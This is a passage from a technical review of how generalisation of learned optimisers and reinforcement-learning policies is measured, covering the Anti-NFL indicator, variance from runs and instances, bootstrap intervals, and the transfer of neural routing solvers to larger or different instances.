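A value of 1 means no change on average, and a higher value is supposed to mean greater robustness. Suppose there is one test suite and higher scores are better. A policy that falls from 0.90 on the training suite to 0.72 on the test suite loses 20%, so its value is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. A policy that scores 0.30 on both suites has a value of exp(0), or 1. The second policy looks more robust, although the first scores more than twice as high on the test suite.

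The exponential keeps the result positive and does not change the order of the policies. But averages of percentage changes are biased towards increases, as described earlier, and the exponential does not correct this. For example, a policy whose performance doubles on one suite and halves on another gets an Anti-NFL of 1.28 instead of 1.

The result also depends on how performance is scored. Example code in *Flexible Usage of Metadata*, part of MetaBox's documentation, plots the best cost found so far divided by the best cost at the start, so lower values are better. If a policy goes from 0.10 in training to 0.28 in testing, the formula gives an Anti-NFL of about 6, which suggests excellent robustness even though the policy did worse. Subtracting each number from 1 gives scores of 0.90 and 0.72, and an Anti-NFL of 0.82. Users therefore need to convert scores to a scale where higher is better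 before calculating the indicator, and to report which scale they used.

### Twenty optimisers on five suites

MetaBox-v2 compares 15 learned optimisers with five classical ones on its own platform. Ten of the learned methods use reinforcement learning, three learn from gradients, one is trained with an evolutionary algorithm, and one, OPRO, prompts a language model to propose solutions. The classical methods are particle swarm optimisation (PSO), differential evolution (DE) and three later versions of DE.

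The learned methods trained on 8 of 24 standard functions, with 1,600 episodes per function. The developers then ran all 20 optimisers 51 times on each of the 16 remaining functions and tested them on four other suites.

| Suite | Instances | Variables | Evaluations allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard functions | 24 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Noisy functions | 24 | 30 | 50,000 |
| Protein docking | 280 | 12 | 2,000 |
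| Drone flight paths | 56 | 30 | 2,500 |
| Tuning of machine-learning models | 935 | 2 to 16 | 2,000 |

A learned method had the best average result on 14 of the 16 standard test functions. But the comparison included 15 learned methods and only 5 classical ones, so a learned method would have come first on about 12 functions even if all 20 had been equally good.

The size of the lead is better evidence, and it varies greatly. The table shows average final values on four of the functions, where lower is better.

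| Function | Best learned method | Best classical method | GLHF | LES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp Ridge | 0.0018 (DEDDQN) | 0.86 (DE) | 965 | 1,099 |
| Schwefel | 0.55 (RLDAS) | 0.58 (JDE21) | 6,827 | 8,044 |
| Gallagher 21 | 0.43 (LDE) | 0.55 (MadDE) | 49 | 58 |
| Lunacek | 24.1 (RLEPSO) | 40.6 (JDE21) | 158 | 179 |

On Sharp Ridge, DEDDQN's value is more than 400 times lower than the best classical method's. On Schwefel and Gallagher 21, the differences are well within the reported error bars. A different learned method is also best on each of these four functions, so someone who had to choose one in advance would gain less than the table suggests.

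Average ranks give a better idea of what one method can achieve. LDE came first, followed by DEDDQN and RLDAS, and all three use reinforcement learning. (The study's text puts DEDDQN first, but the ranking printed with its results puts LDE ahead.) Two classical methods, SHADE and MadDE, came fourth and fifth, ahead of the other 12 learned methods. Training on similar functions can therefore produce a better optimiser than the classical ones, but in this test it usually did not.

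On the four other suites, classical methods such as DE and SHADE performed more consistently, while almost all the learned methods did well on some suites and badly on others. DEDDQN, for example, ranked second on the standard functions but did poorly on protein docking. The developers conclude that the ability of learned methods to generalise appears to have been overestimated. They show these results as curves of normalised performance, so it is hard to judge how large the classical methods' advantage is.

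Anti-NFL ranks the learned methods in a very different order. The last column of the table is the logarithm of the indicator, which recovers the average relative change.

| Method | Training | Rank among 20 on standard test functions | Anti-NFL | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDE | Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.778 | −25% |
| DEDDQN | Reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.773 | −26% |
| RLDAS | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.433 | −84% |
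| GLHF | Gradients | Joint 16 | 2.517 | +92% |
| LES | Evolution | 19 | 2.702 | +99% |
| OPRO | Prompted language model | 20 | 0.325 | −112% |

GLHF and LES have by far the highest Anti-NFL values, although they are among the weakest optimisers on the standard functions. Their performance nearly doubled on average on other suites. A low starting point could explain this. A policy that scores 0.20 in training and 0.40 elsewhere gets an Anti-NFL of 2.72, about the same as LES, but is still far worse than a policy that falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The developers warn that a high Anti-NFL does not make a method superior, since it may do badly in both training and testing.

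At least one of OPRO's performance scores must have been negative if the developers applied the Anti-NFL formula as published. If scores can't be negative, the largest possible loss is 100% and the lowest possible Anti-NFL is about 0.37, but OPRO's is 0.325. Percentage changes are hard to interpret on a scale that crosses zero.

RLDAS has a low value because, according to the developers, its policy design does not carry over to problems with a different number of variables. All the methods were trained on functions of ten variables, and most of the other suites use functions with more.

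RLDAS did better on *learning efficiency*, which divides performance by hours of training. DEDDQN performed well but took hundreds of hours to train, while LES and OPRO had the lowest efficiency. Dividing by training time can favour a weak policy. A policy that scores 0.3 after one hour has an efficiency of 0.3, compared with 0.09 for a policy that scores 0.9 after ten hours.

### Other reasons for a drop

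The number of evaluations changed along with the functions. An optimiser that had 20,000 evaluations per run in training had only 2,000 or 2,500 on three of the other suites. Almost any optimiser does worse with a tenth of the evaluations, and a policy that has learned to explore widely at first may use them all before it starts refining its solutions. Part of a drop in performance could therefore come from the shorter runs.

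Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, compared two kinds of solver with and without a learned model that screens candidate solutions, keeping the number of evaluations equal. The model could improve results, but how much it helped depended on the solver. Their experiment isolates the effect of the model, which a comparison between suites with different evaluation limits cannot do.

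The classical methods could have served as a control in the MetaBox-v2 study. DE did not train on the eight functions, so a change in its performance between suites can't come from overfitting to them. If DE lost 20% on average and LDE lost 25%, most of LDE's loss would probably come from the suites and their evaluation limits. The study reports Anti-NFL only for the 15 learned methods, so readers can't make this comparison.

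In 2023, Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about robustness, that learned methods coped better with different problem sets than classical methods did. CMA-ES was strong on the standard functions but fell behind several learned methods on protein docking, where DEDQN came first in one version of the test and third in the other. However, the learned methods had already trained on other protein-docking instances, 70 of the 280 in one version and 210 in the other. The 2023 result therefore shows that a learned method can adapt well if it trains on each new kind of problem. In the 2025 study, the learned methods trained only on eight standard functions, so its results show how they perform without that training.

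## Averaging over instances and training runs

A reported score is usually an average over test instances, and often over several training runs too. Chance affects both averages. For example, the MetaBox-v2 comparison repeats the search 51 times per function, which shows how much results vary by chance between searches, but not whether the method would do as well if it were trained again.

### Four sources of variation

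Two training runs with identical settings start from different random weights and collect different experience, so they produce different policies. A policy would also have learned different things from a different set of 200 training levels. The test instances may happen to be easy or hard. A policy that samples its actions can succeed in one episode and fail in the next on the same instance.

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that finds the best of several options in few tries, gives a formula that covers all of these except the draw of training instances. With m training runs, K test instances for each run and N episodes on each instance, the variance of the average score is

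$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{instance}}^2}{mK}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{mKN}.$$

Each σ is the standard deviation due to one source of variation. One of the experiments used 3 runs, 300 instances per run and 15 episodes per instance. Suppose the standard deviations in success rate are 5 percentage points between runs, 20 between instances and 40 between episodes. The average then has a standard error of about 3.0 points, nearly all of it from the training runs. Using ten times as many test instances would only reduce it to 2.9 points, while using four times as many runs would halve it. Treating all 13,500 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 points.

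The formula assumes that each run is tested on new instances. In most studies all runs share one test set, and if that set happens to suit the method, adding runs doesn't correct for it. With 100 runs on the same 300 instances, the standard error would be 1.3 points instead of 0.5.

What an error bar covers therefore depends on what varied in the experiment.

| Error bar based on | Covers | Leaves out |
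|---|---|---|
| One policy, many episodes on one instance | Chance within an episode | Other test instances, training runs and training sets |
| One policy, many test instances | Test instances, chance within an episode | Other training runs and training sets |
| Several runs, same training and test sets | Training runs, chance within an episode | Other training and test instances |
| Several runs, each with new training and test sets | All four sources | Instances from another distribution |

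The half-point standard error given earlier for CoinRun scores belongs in the second row. Each of the five CoinRun runs also used a newly drawn training set, so the spread between runs includes variation from the choice of training levels. When every run trains on the same 200 levels, readers can't tell how much the result depends on which levels were chosen.

### How many runs a comparison needs

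*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, calculates how many training runs each method needs before a gain is convincing. A 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. These numbers fit a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs. The guide warns against using the spread between prompts in this calculation, because only the spread between separate training runs is relevant.

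Small numbers of runs can also hide how uncertain a result is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

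Agarwal and colleagues provided the main evidence behind current practice. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with about two to three hours of play per run. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. They drew small samples from their 100 runs to see how much such results depend on luck. The median score over the games stabilised only with about 50 to 100 runs. The published medians may have ranked one pair of algorithms in the wrong order.

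The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose three games have true average scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so the true median is 0.5. The game that averages 0.5 scores 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the other half, while the other two games give the same score in every run. With one run per game, the median is either 0.4 or 0.9, and averages 0.65. In the Atari data, the bias in one algorithm's median with five runs was more than a third of that algorithm's lead over another.

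Scoring a program by its best run instead of its average rewards luck. In the final round of the Procgen competition that Mohanty and colleagues describe, a program's score was the highest of three trials. Suppose two programs both average 0.60, but their scores have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10 across trials. Their best of three would average about 0.62 and 0.68, so the more variable program would usually win.

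The units in Agarwal and colleagues' Atari study are whole games, not instances of one problem. Each agent plays the game it trained on, so the scores don't measure transfer. The study's statistical methods also work for new instances, with some changes.

### One set of scores, several summaries

Suppose two policies are each tested on eight instances, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The uneven policy scores 0.8 on six instances and 0 on the other two. The steady policy scores 0.7 on all eight.

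| Measure | Meaning | Uneven | Steady | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 0.6 | 0.7 | Steady |
| Median | Middle score | 0.8 | 0.7 | Uneven |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Average of the middle half of the scores | 0.8 | 0.7 | Uneven |
| Average rank | Average position on each instance, 1 being best | 1.25 | 1.75 | Uneven |
| Probability of improvement | Chance of beating the other policy on a random instance | 75% | 25% | Uneven |
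| Shortfall below 1 | Average amount by which scores miss the target of 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Steady |

The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest of the eight scores and averages the rest. The uneven policy's failures are its two lowest scores, so the remaining four are all 0.8. With several runs, the IQM pools the scores from all instances and runs before trimming. Eight instances and five runs give 40 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 20.

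The probability of improvement compares every run of one policy with every run of the other on the same instance, counts a tie as half a win, and then averages over instances. If one policy's runs score 0.9 and 0.5 and the other's score 0.7 and 0.4, the first wins three of the four comparisons, or 75%. The size of a win does not affect the result. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues found that several methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the method they were supposed to improve on.

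Average rank also doesn't reflect the size of a win, and it depends on which other policies are compared. If we add three weak policies that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on every instance, the uneven policy comes last on the two instances it fails. Its average rank worsens to 2.0, while the steady policy stays at 1.75 and now ranks first.

Agarwal and colleagues call the shortfall the "optimality gap". It is unrelated to both the generalisation gap and the gap to the best known solution. Scores above the target get no extra credit, so the measure suits a user who only needs to meet a certain standard.

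A *performance profile* avoids choosing a single number. It plots the share of scores above each threshold:

| Threshold | Uneven | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.7. A user who needs at least 0.5 on every instance should choose the steady policy, and one who benefits only from scores above 0.75 should choose the uneven one. When scores can't be negative, the area under the curve equals the mean score.

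### The case for the IQM and the case for the mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM because a few games can dominate the mean and the median needs too many runs. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human reference, which raised their means over all 55 games tested. The median also ignores most of the scores. If the uneven policy failed on a third instance, its median would still be 0.8, but its IQM would fall to 0.6.

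Cobbe and colleagues chose the mean for Procgen. They had designed the games to be similarly difficult, so they saw no need to protect against outliers and considered the mean a better signal than the median. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the IQM a year later, so this was not an argument against it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Procgen scores run from 0 to 1, so one game out of 16 can change the mean by at most about 0.06, which removes the main reason for trimming. Agarwal and colleagues objected to Procgen papers that divided each score by PPO's, which produced very large values on some games. They recommend Cobbe and colleagues' fixed constants instead. One of the measures they recommend, the average shortfall below 1, equals 1 minus the mean when no score exceeds 1, so it ranks algorithms exactly as the mean does.

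Games of similar difficulty can still influence a comparison unequally. The ten best competition entries had similar scores on four of the games, but several of them differed greatly on Leaper and Dodgeball.

A more serious drawback of the IQM for results on new instances is that it can exclude low outliers, which are often failures, if they make up no more than a quarter of the scores. If the uneven policy learned to solve its two failed instances, its IQM would stay at 0.8. The mean is therefore the better default when scores have a known upper limit. The IQM is more useful when they have none, but a profile or a worst-case measure should accompany it.

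Trimming can also hide failed training runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) reports the IQM over 50 or 100 runs on each task, and on two of the tasks some runs crash early. If 20 of 100 runs crash, all 20 are among the 25 lowest scores, which the IQM discards, so it doesn't reflect the 20% risk of a crash for someone who can do only one run.

### How the stratified bootstrap works

To show the uncertainty in these measures, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the training. For eight instances with five runs each, it works as follows:

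1. For each instance, draw five scores at random from its five runs. The same score may appear more than once.
2. Calculate the mean, IQM or another measure from the resulting 40 scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that each instance contributes exactly five scores every time, so a hard instance never drops out or counts double. The interval therefore reflects variation from new training runs on the same instances, but not from new instances.

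In the Atari data, these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game and too narrow with three. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain why in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. A bootstrap from n runs understates the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With three runs, this makes the interval about 18% too narrow. With two runs per method and little other variation, a nominal 95% interval for the difference between two equally good methods contains zero only two-thirds of the time.

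Two methods may differ even if their intervals overlap. Researchers should calculate an interval for the difference in performance, using the same test instances for both methods so that the overall difficulty of the set cancels out.

### Resampling instances as well

If every training run gives exactly the scores in the eight-instance example, resampling the runs changes nothing. The steady policy then leads by 0.1 in mean score with an interval of zero width, which is correct for these eight instances.

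To draw conclusions about new instances, researchers also have to resample the instances. They draw eight instances from the original eight, again with repeats, and keep both policies' scores on each. The instances the uneven policy fails on make up two of the eight on average, but none in 10% of the draws and at least five in about 3%. The 95% interval for the steady policy's lead now runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so eight instances are too few to show which policy is better on new ones. With the IQM, the interval is wider, from −0.1 to 0.5.

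The steady policy's own interval still has no width, because a bootstrap can't produce a failure that never occurred. A Wilson interval avoids this problem for success rates. It is calculated from a formula instead of by resampling. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses one to report how likely a new training run is to reach the second phase of a task. When all 50 runs reach it, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. With eight successes out of eight, it would be about 68% to 100%.

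Resampling only the instances causes the opposite error. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies learning from long-term records of people and households and does not use reinforcement learning, estimates an effect of 0.0037. When the researchers averaged five training runs first and resampled only the households, the interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they resampled the runs too, it was −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

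Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the games, which made the Atari intervals much wider. The Atari games are not a random sample from a larger collection, so it is hard to say which other games these intervals apply to. CoinRun levels do come from a random generator, so resampling them supports a claim about the generator's other levels. Knopov and Shvai point out that neither method accounts for the choice of benchmark.

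### When one policy faces every instance

The standard procedure draws runs separately for each instance. This is appropriate for Atari, where a separate policy is trained for each game. But when a single policy is tested on all the instances, a good training run tends to do well on most of them, and drawing runs separately removes this correlation between scores.

Suppose three training runs produce policies that solve 40%, 50% and 60% of episodes on each of 48 instances. If the bootstrap draws runs separately for each instance, the high and low draws mostly cancel, and the interval is about 48.7% to 51.3%. If it draws whole runs, the interval is 40% to 60%, which reflects the differences between the runs much better.

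When all runs share the same instances, a *crossed bootstrap* draws runs and instances independently and uses the scores of every selected run on every selected instance. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026), a study of language-model agents, does this with three runs and eight tasks. It reports a difference of 0.45 with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, but doesn't rely on the interval because there are so few runs and tasks.

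*GraSP* (2026), another paper on language-model agents, draws three runs and then a new set of instances within each run. Its runs repeat the same tasks with different random sampling, without retraining. Because all three runs share the same instances, drawing a new set for each run treats them as if there were three times as many. This makes the part of the interval that comes from instances too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

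### What papers reported in 2026

Many reinforcement learning papers now follow Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested an agent that averages the predictions of five large networks. With five runs on each of the 26 Atari games, they report an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single network of the original size and 0.72 for one enlarged to a similar total size. They also report bootstrap intervals and a performance profile. The new agent beat the original on 15 of the 26 games. If the two agents were equally good, the new one would win at least 15 games about 28% of the time. The larger IQM therefore reflects the size of the wins more than their number.

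In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained robot policy in simulation on up to 144 tasks, each to pick up a certain object in a certain scene. One test used six objects absent from this training, in eight scenes each. They trained each method three times, ran 32 episodes per test task and reported average success rates with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. Their best method, which used reinforcement learning, raised success on the new objects by up to 39 points over the pretrained policy.

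The test used 4,608 episodes per method, so chance within episodes adds less than one point to the standard error. The three training runs add more uncertainty, and the intervals are probably too narrow. They are narrower still if Korniak and colleagues drew runs separately for each task, as the standard procedure does. Even so, luck in training is unlikely to explain a gain of 39 points.

It is much less certain how large the gain would be on six other objects. With 144 training tasks, the best method succeeded 58% of the time with atomisers and 12% with wine bottles. The bootstrap keeps the six objects fixed, so its intervals do not reflect this variation between objects. They also do not account for the choice of training tasks, which affects the result. In a separate experiment, policies trained with this method to pick up a spatula did better with knives than policies trained to pick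 up a box.

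## Performance when test instances come from elsewhere

An error bar that covers new training runs and new instances still applies only to instances from the same source, and many users have instances from a different source. For example, a company's delivery stops are not scattered uniformly over a square, and a language model trained to shop on a simulated website may next have to answer questions or tidy a house.

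### From generated instances to competition instances

In FrontierCO, an optimisation benchmark by Feng and colleagues, solvers are trained on generated instances and tested on instances from competitions and public libraries. Its eight problems include the travelling salesperson problem, delivery routing with limited vehicle capacity, placing facilities near customers, scheduling jobs on machines, and the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect certain points of a network using links with the least total weight.

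Each problem has an easy and a hard test set. On the easy instances, the best classical solvers often come within 1% of the optimum in an hour. The optimum is unknown for many of the hard instances. Size alone does not make an instance hard. The easy Steiner tree networks have up to 71,184 points and the hard ones at most 4,096, but the leading classical solver cannot finish most of the hard ones in an hour.

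Feng and colleagues ran 16 learned solvers, including some in which a language model writes the solving program. Each solver had one hour per instance and one processor core, and the neural solvers also had a GPU. For the travelling salesperson problem, the easy set has 29 instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the hard set has 19 with 10,000 to 10 million. The table gives average bounded gaps for the classical solver LKH-3 and three neural solvers.

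| Solver | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.03% | 2.89% |
| SIL | 2.51% | 21.34% |
| DIFUSCO | 4.19% | 69.04% |
| LEHD | 10.23% | 76.84% |

LEHD, which learned from examples of good tours, had an earlier reported gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark of random instances. The two figures measure different things, so the hundredfold difference between them does not show that its error grew by that much.

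### What the 77% measures

The 0.72% is an ordinary gap to the best-known solution, while FrontierCO uses the bounded gap. LEHD's bounded gap of 10.23% on the easy set corresponds to an average ordinary gap of at least 11.4%, so the difference in definitions makes the drop in performance look slightly smaller than it is.

On the hard set, missing solutions matter more. A solver that runs out of time or memory scores 100% on that instance. Suppose one solver finds tours with a bounded gap of 5% on half of the instances and nothing on the rest, while another always finds tours with a bounded gap of 52.5%, which are more than twice as long as the best known. Both average 52.5%, so the average doesn't distinguish a good solver that is too slow on half of the instances from one that finds poor tours on all of them.

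DIFUSCO's results fit the first pattern. Its hard-set gaps have a mean of 69.04% and a standard deviation of 45.57 points. Both numbers would match exactly if it returned no tour on 13 of the 19 instances and tours with an average gap of 1.96% on the other six. LEHD's numbers fit 13 missing tours and six tours with an average gap of about 27%. The count for LEHD is less certain because its average running time of 1,347 seconds seems too short for 13 failures that each count as 3,600 seconds.

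LEHD is slow on large instances. It adds one city at a time, so it would have to run its network 10 million times on the largest instance. In a separate timing test, it took 4,767 seconds to produce a single tour of 18,512 cities.

The easy set is therefore better evidence about transfer. All the solvers in the table returned tours there, and LEHD still did far worse than on its original benchmark. Both the size and the layout of the instances had changed, so this result does not show which caused the drop. LEHD's results on delivery routing suggest that size mattered. Its gap was 1.97% on the easy instances, which have 200 to 483 stops, but it returned no valid solutions for the hard ones, which have 3,000 to 30,000.

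### The solvers trained by reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues describe four of the solvers as trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares these four solvers' bounded gaps on the hard sets with those of another learned solver and the best classical solver.

| Problem | Reinforcement learning | Other learned solver | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 55.35% (tMDP), 55.35% (SORREL) | 55.35% (GCNN) | 0.01% |
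| Job scheduling | 1.50% (MPGN) | 1.03% (L-RHO) | 0.01% |
| Steiner tree | 13.10% | 13.10% | 0.50% |

For facility location, tMDP and SORREL choose each split as an exact solver repeatedly divides a problem into smaller ones. Earlier tests of such policies used at most 100 facilities and 400 customers. On FrontierCO's easy instances, which have 1,000 of each, tMDP and SORREL reached gaps of 3.54% and 3.46%. GCNN, which learned the same kind of choice by imitation, reached 3.22%, compared with 6.50% for the solver without learned guidance. Learned guidance can therefore still help on much larger instances.

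On the hard instances, which have 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers, the three solvers have the same average to two decimal places. Their learned choices probably made no difference there, perhaps because the solvers reached the one-hour time limit before those choices could have an effect.

The identical Steiner tree results may have a similar cause. Both networks only predict which extra points to include, and a fixed rule then builds the tree. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on Steiner tree instances without ordinary map distances, it made no progress in predicting those points. The 13.10% may therefore mostly reflect the fixed rule.

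MPGN did best of the four. It produced schedules within 1.50% of the best known in 69 seconds on average, while the classical solver took the full hour to get within 0.01%. On each of the three problems, the solvers trained by reinforcement learning scored within half a point of the other learned solver. These results give no reason to think that reinforcement learning caused the failures or protected against them.

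### From 20 cities to 100

A more controlled test changes only the number of cities. In *A comparison of state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Schröder, Kastius and Schlosser (2026) trained policies on random 20-city instances and tested them on up to 100 cities. All the policies used the kind of attention network that Kool and colleagues designed. The table converts the published average tour lengths to ordinary gaps, using the average optimal lengths given at the start of the report.

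| Algorithm | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | 100 cities, trained on 15 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| PPO | 2.3% | 11.8% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| A2C | 2.7% | 13.1% | 28.5% | 23.0% |
| Policy gradient | 5.9% | 17.8% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| DQN | 2.3% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 26.7% |

DQN ties for second place at 20 cities and comes last at 100. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to how it chooses the next city. DQN predicts the remaining tour length for each possible next city and picks the one with the lowest prediction. Remaining lengths in a 100-city instance are much larger than any in its training. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns such predictions, but uses them only to train a separate policy, which chooses the cities at test time.

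The last column supports this explanation. The agents in that column trained on a mixture of 15-city and 25-city instances, so the average size was still 20. DQN improved more than any other algorithm, and simple policy gradient did not improve at all. Even a narrow range of sizes seems to help a network that has to predict lengths.

SAC also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. Schröder and colleagues suggest this makes the policy more robust, but they did not test SAC without that reward. Their comparison uses one agent per algorithm and training set, so luck in training may account for some of the smaller differences.

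### From 100 cities to 2,000

*A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (Irazusta Garmendia, 2026) describes NICO, a newer policy that transfers much further. NICO improves a complete tour instead of building one. At each step, it makes a 2-opt move, which removes two links from the tour and reconnects the two pieces the other way round. NICO first learned to imitate an exhaustive search two moves ahead and then trained by reinforcement learning. It never trained on more than 100 cities.

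The table compares it with two older learned policies and with a greedy rule that always makes the best available 2-opt move. The learned policies start from a random tour and make ten moves per city.

| Method | 100 cities | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 2,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 0.14% | 0.82% | 1.13% | 1.40% |
| Greedy 2-opt | 7.85% | 10.11% | 10.68% | 11.15% |
| 2-opt DRL | 1.07% | 12.22% | 35.93% | 81.00% |
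| NeuOpt | 0.36% | 689% | 1,229% | Out of memory |

A random tour of 1,000 cities is more than 2,000% longer than the optimal one, so NeuOpt, with a gap of 1,229%, improved the random tour considerably but was still very far from a good one. At 100 cities, its training size, it was nearly as good as NICO. Testing only at the training size would not have shown the difference, as Joshi and colleagues found with networks that build tours.

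Irazusta Garmendia attributes the older policies' failure to inputs whose meaning depends on the number of cities. Links in a good tour of 1,000 random cities are about a third as long as in a tour of 100, so a network that reads raw lengths receives unfamiliar values. NICO instead receives relative lengths, such as a link's length compared with that of its neighbours. A formula outside the network calculates exactly how much distance each move would save, and the network learns only when to depart from the ranking by distance saved.

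In an experiment that varied the two choices separately, the gaps at 1,000 cities were as follows:

| Inputs | Network must estimate savings | Exact savings supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and raw lengths | 22.8% | 3.10% |
| Relative lengths and angles | 1,624% | 1.13% |

Without the exact savings, relative inputs make results much worse, because the network can't work out from relative lengths alone how much a move saves. With the exact savings, relative inputs cut the gap by almost two-thirds. Someone who tested relative inputs only in the older design would have rejected them.

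Reinforcement learning also contributed to the result. Imitation and reinforcement learning together reached a gap of 1.14% at 1,000 cities in 12 hours of training. Imitation alone reached 2.08% in about the same time, and reinforcement learning from a random start reached 1.70% in 43 hours.

### When the distances or constraints change

NICO also did well on 43 library instances with up to 1,002 cities, where its average gap was 1.07%. It did less well when road distances replaced straight-line distances. With 200 stops, its gaps on three test sets ranged from 2.12% to 4.15%. Iterated 2-opt, a classical method that alternates between improving the tour and disturbing it at random, had gaps of 1.64% to 2.10%. NICO still received exact savings, so the problem must lie in what the network had learned from straight-line distances.

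After further reinforcement learning on road distances, the gaps fell to between 0.68% and 0.77%, and they were no larger for towns left out of this training than for towns included in it. The retrained policy therefore transferred to new road networks, although the original policy had not transferred well from straight-line distances to road distances.

Vehicle capacities also make transfer across sizes harder. A version of NICO for delivery routing, trained on at most 100 stops, had a gap of 1.52% at 100 stops and 8.98% at 1,000, where iterated 2-opt had a gap of 11.38%. All methods started from the same simple solutions, which were already within 14.1% of the reference.

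In the orienteering problem, a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) tests policies trained on random graphs with 100 points on library instances with 2,000 to 5,934 points. On these instances, its new training method has a gap of 36.24%, compared with 75.99% for the standard version. This is clearly better, but the policy still misses over a third of the achievable prizes, so it has not transferred well. Policies trained on small graphs did best on small test instances, and policies adapted to large graphs did best on the largest.

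Another way to handle large instances is to train on them. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) first train a network on optimal solutions to small instances. They then continue with reinforcement learning on instances of the target size, up to 10,000 cities, where optimal solutions take too much computation to find. Reinforcement learning is practical here because the reward needs only the length of the route. The final test is not zero-shot with respect to size, since the network has already trained on instances of that size.

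Most of these tests change several properties at once. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on layout in *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts*. They train a policy on evenly scattered, clustered and mixed stops and test it on four other layouts, including a grid. Such a test can show whether a policy depends on the layouts it was trained on, which a test on library instances of many sizes cannot show.

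### Time and hardware

Reports of fast neural solvers often compare them with classical solvers looking for the exact optimum. Feng and colleagues also compared solvers in their fast settings. The table shows the gap and running time on two library instances.

| Solver | 1,002 cities | 18,512 cities |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.70% in 0.2 s | 1.22% in 5 s |
| SIL | 0.82% in 27 s | 5.56% in 41 s |
| DIFUSCO | 4.25% in 3 s | 30.67% in 266 s |
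| LEHD | 17.02% in 6 s | 29.64% in 4,767 s |

LKH-3 was faster and more accurate on these instances, even though the neural solvers ran on a GPU. A comparison that gave LKH-3 a full hour would not have shown how quickly it finds good tours.

Schröder and colleagues report that their SAC policy solves a 100-city instance in about 45 milliseconds, 20 times faster than the exact solver Gurobi, but its tours are about 20% longer than Gurobi's optimal ones. A simple heuristic is a fairer comparison. In Irazusta Garmendia's tests, going to the nearest unvisited city each time and then applying greedy 2-opt gave a gap of 4.68% on 100-city instances and took about 0.24 seconds for all 128 of them. The hardware differed, so the times are not directly comparable, but these results provide no evidence that the SAC policy offers a useful trade-off between speed and quality.

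NICO's main comparison gives most methods the same number of moves, which measures how well they choose moves but not how long they take. At 1,000 cities, NICO took 429 seconds for 128 instances on a GPU, and iterated 2-opt took 104 seconds, with a gap of 7.76%. LKH-3 took 679 seconds on a 12-core processor and came within 0.002% of the optimum. NICO's transfer across sizes is impressive for a learned policy, but LKH-3 would still be the better choice for most users planning plain tours.

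Comparisons between methods also depend on how training is measured. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods, POMO and GRPO, after the same number of network updates. By this measure POMO looks slightly better, with GRPO's solutions within 1.6% of POMO's. However, POMO had seen 80 million different instances by then, while GRPO had seen 10 million because it makes more updates from each one. A generator can easily supply more instances, but they may be scarce when they have to come from real deliveries.

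### Language-model agents on harder tasks

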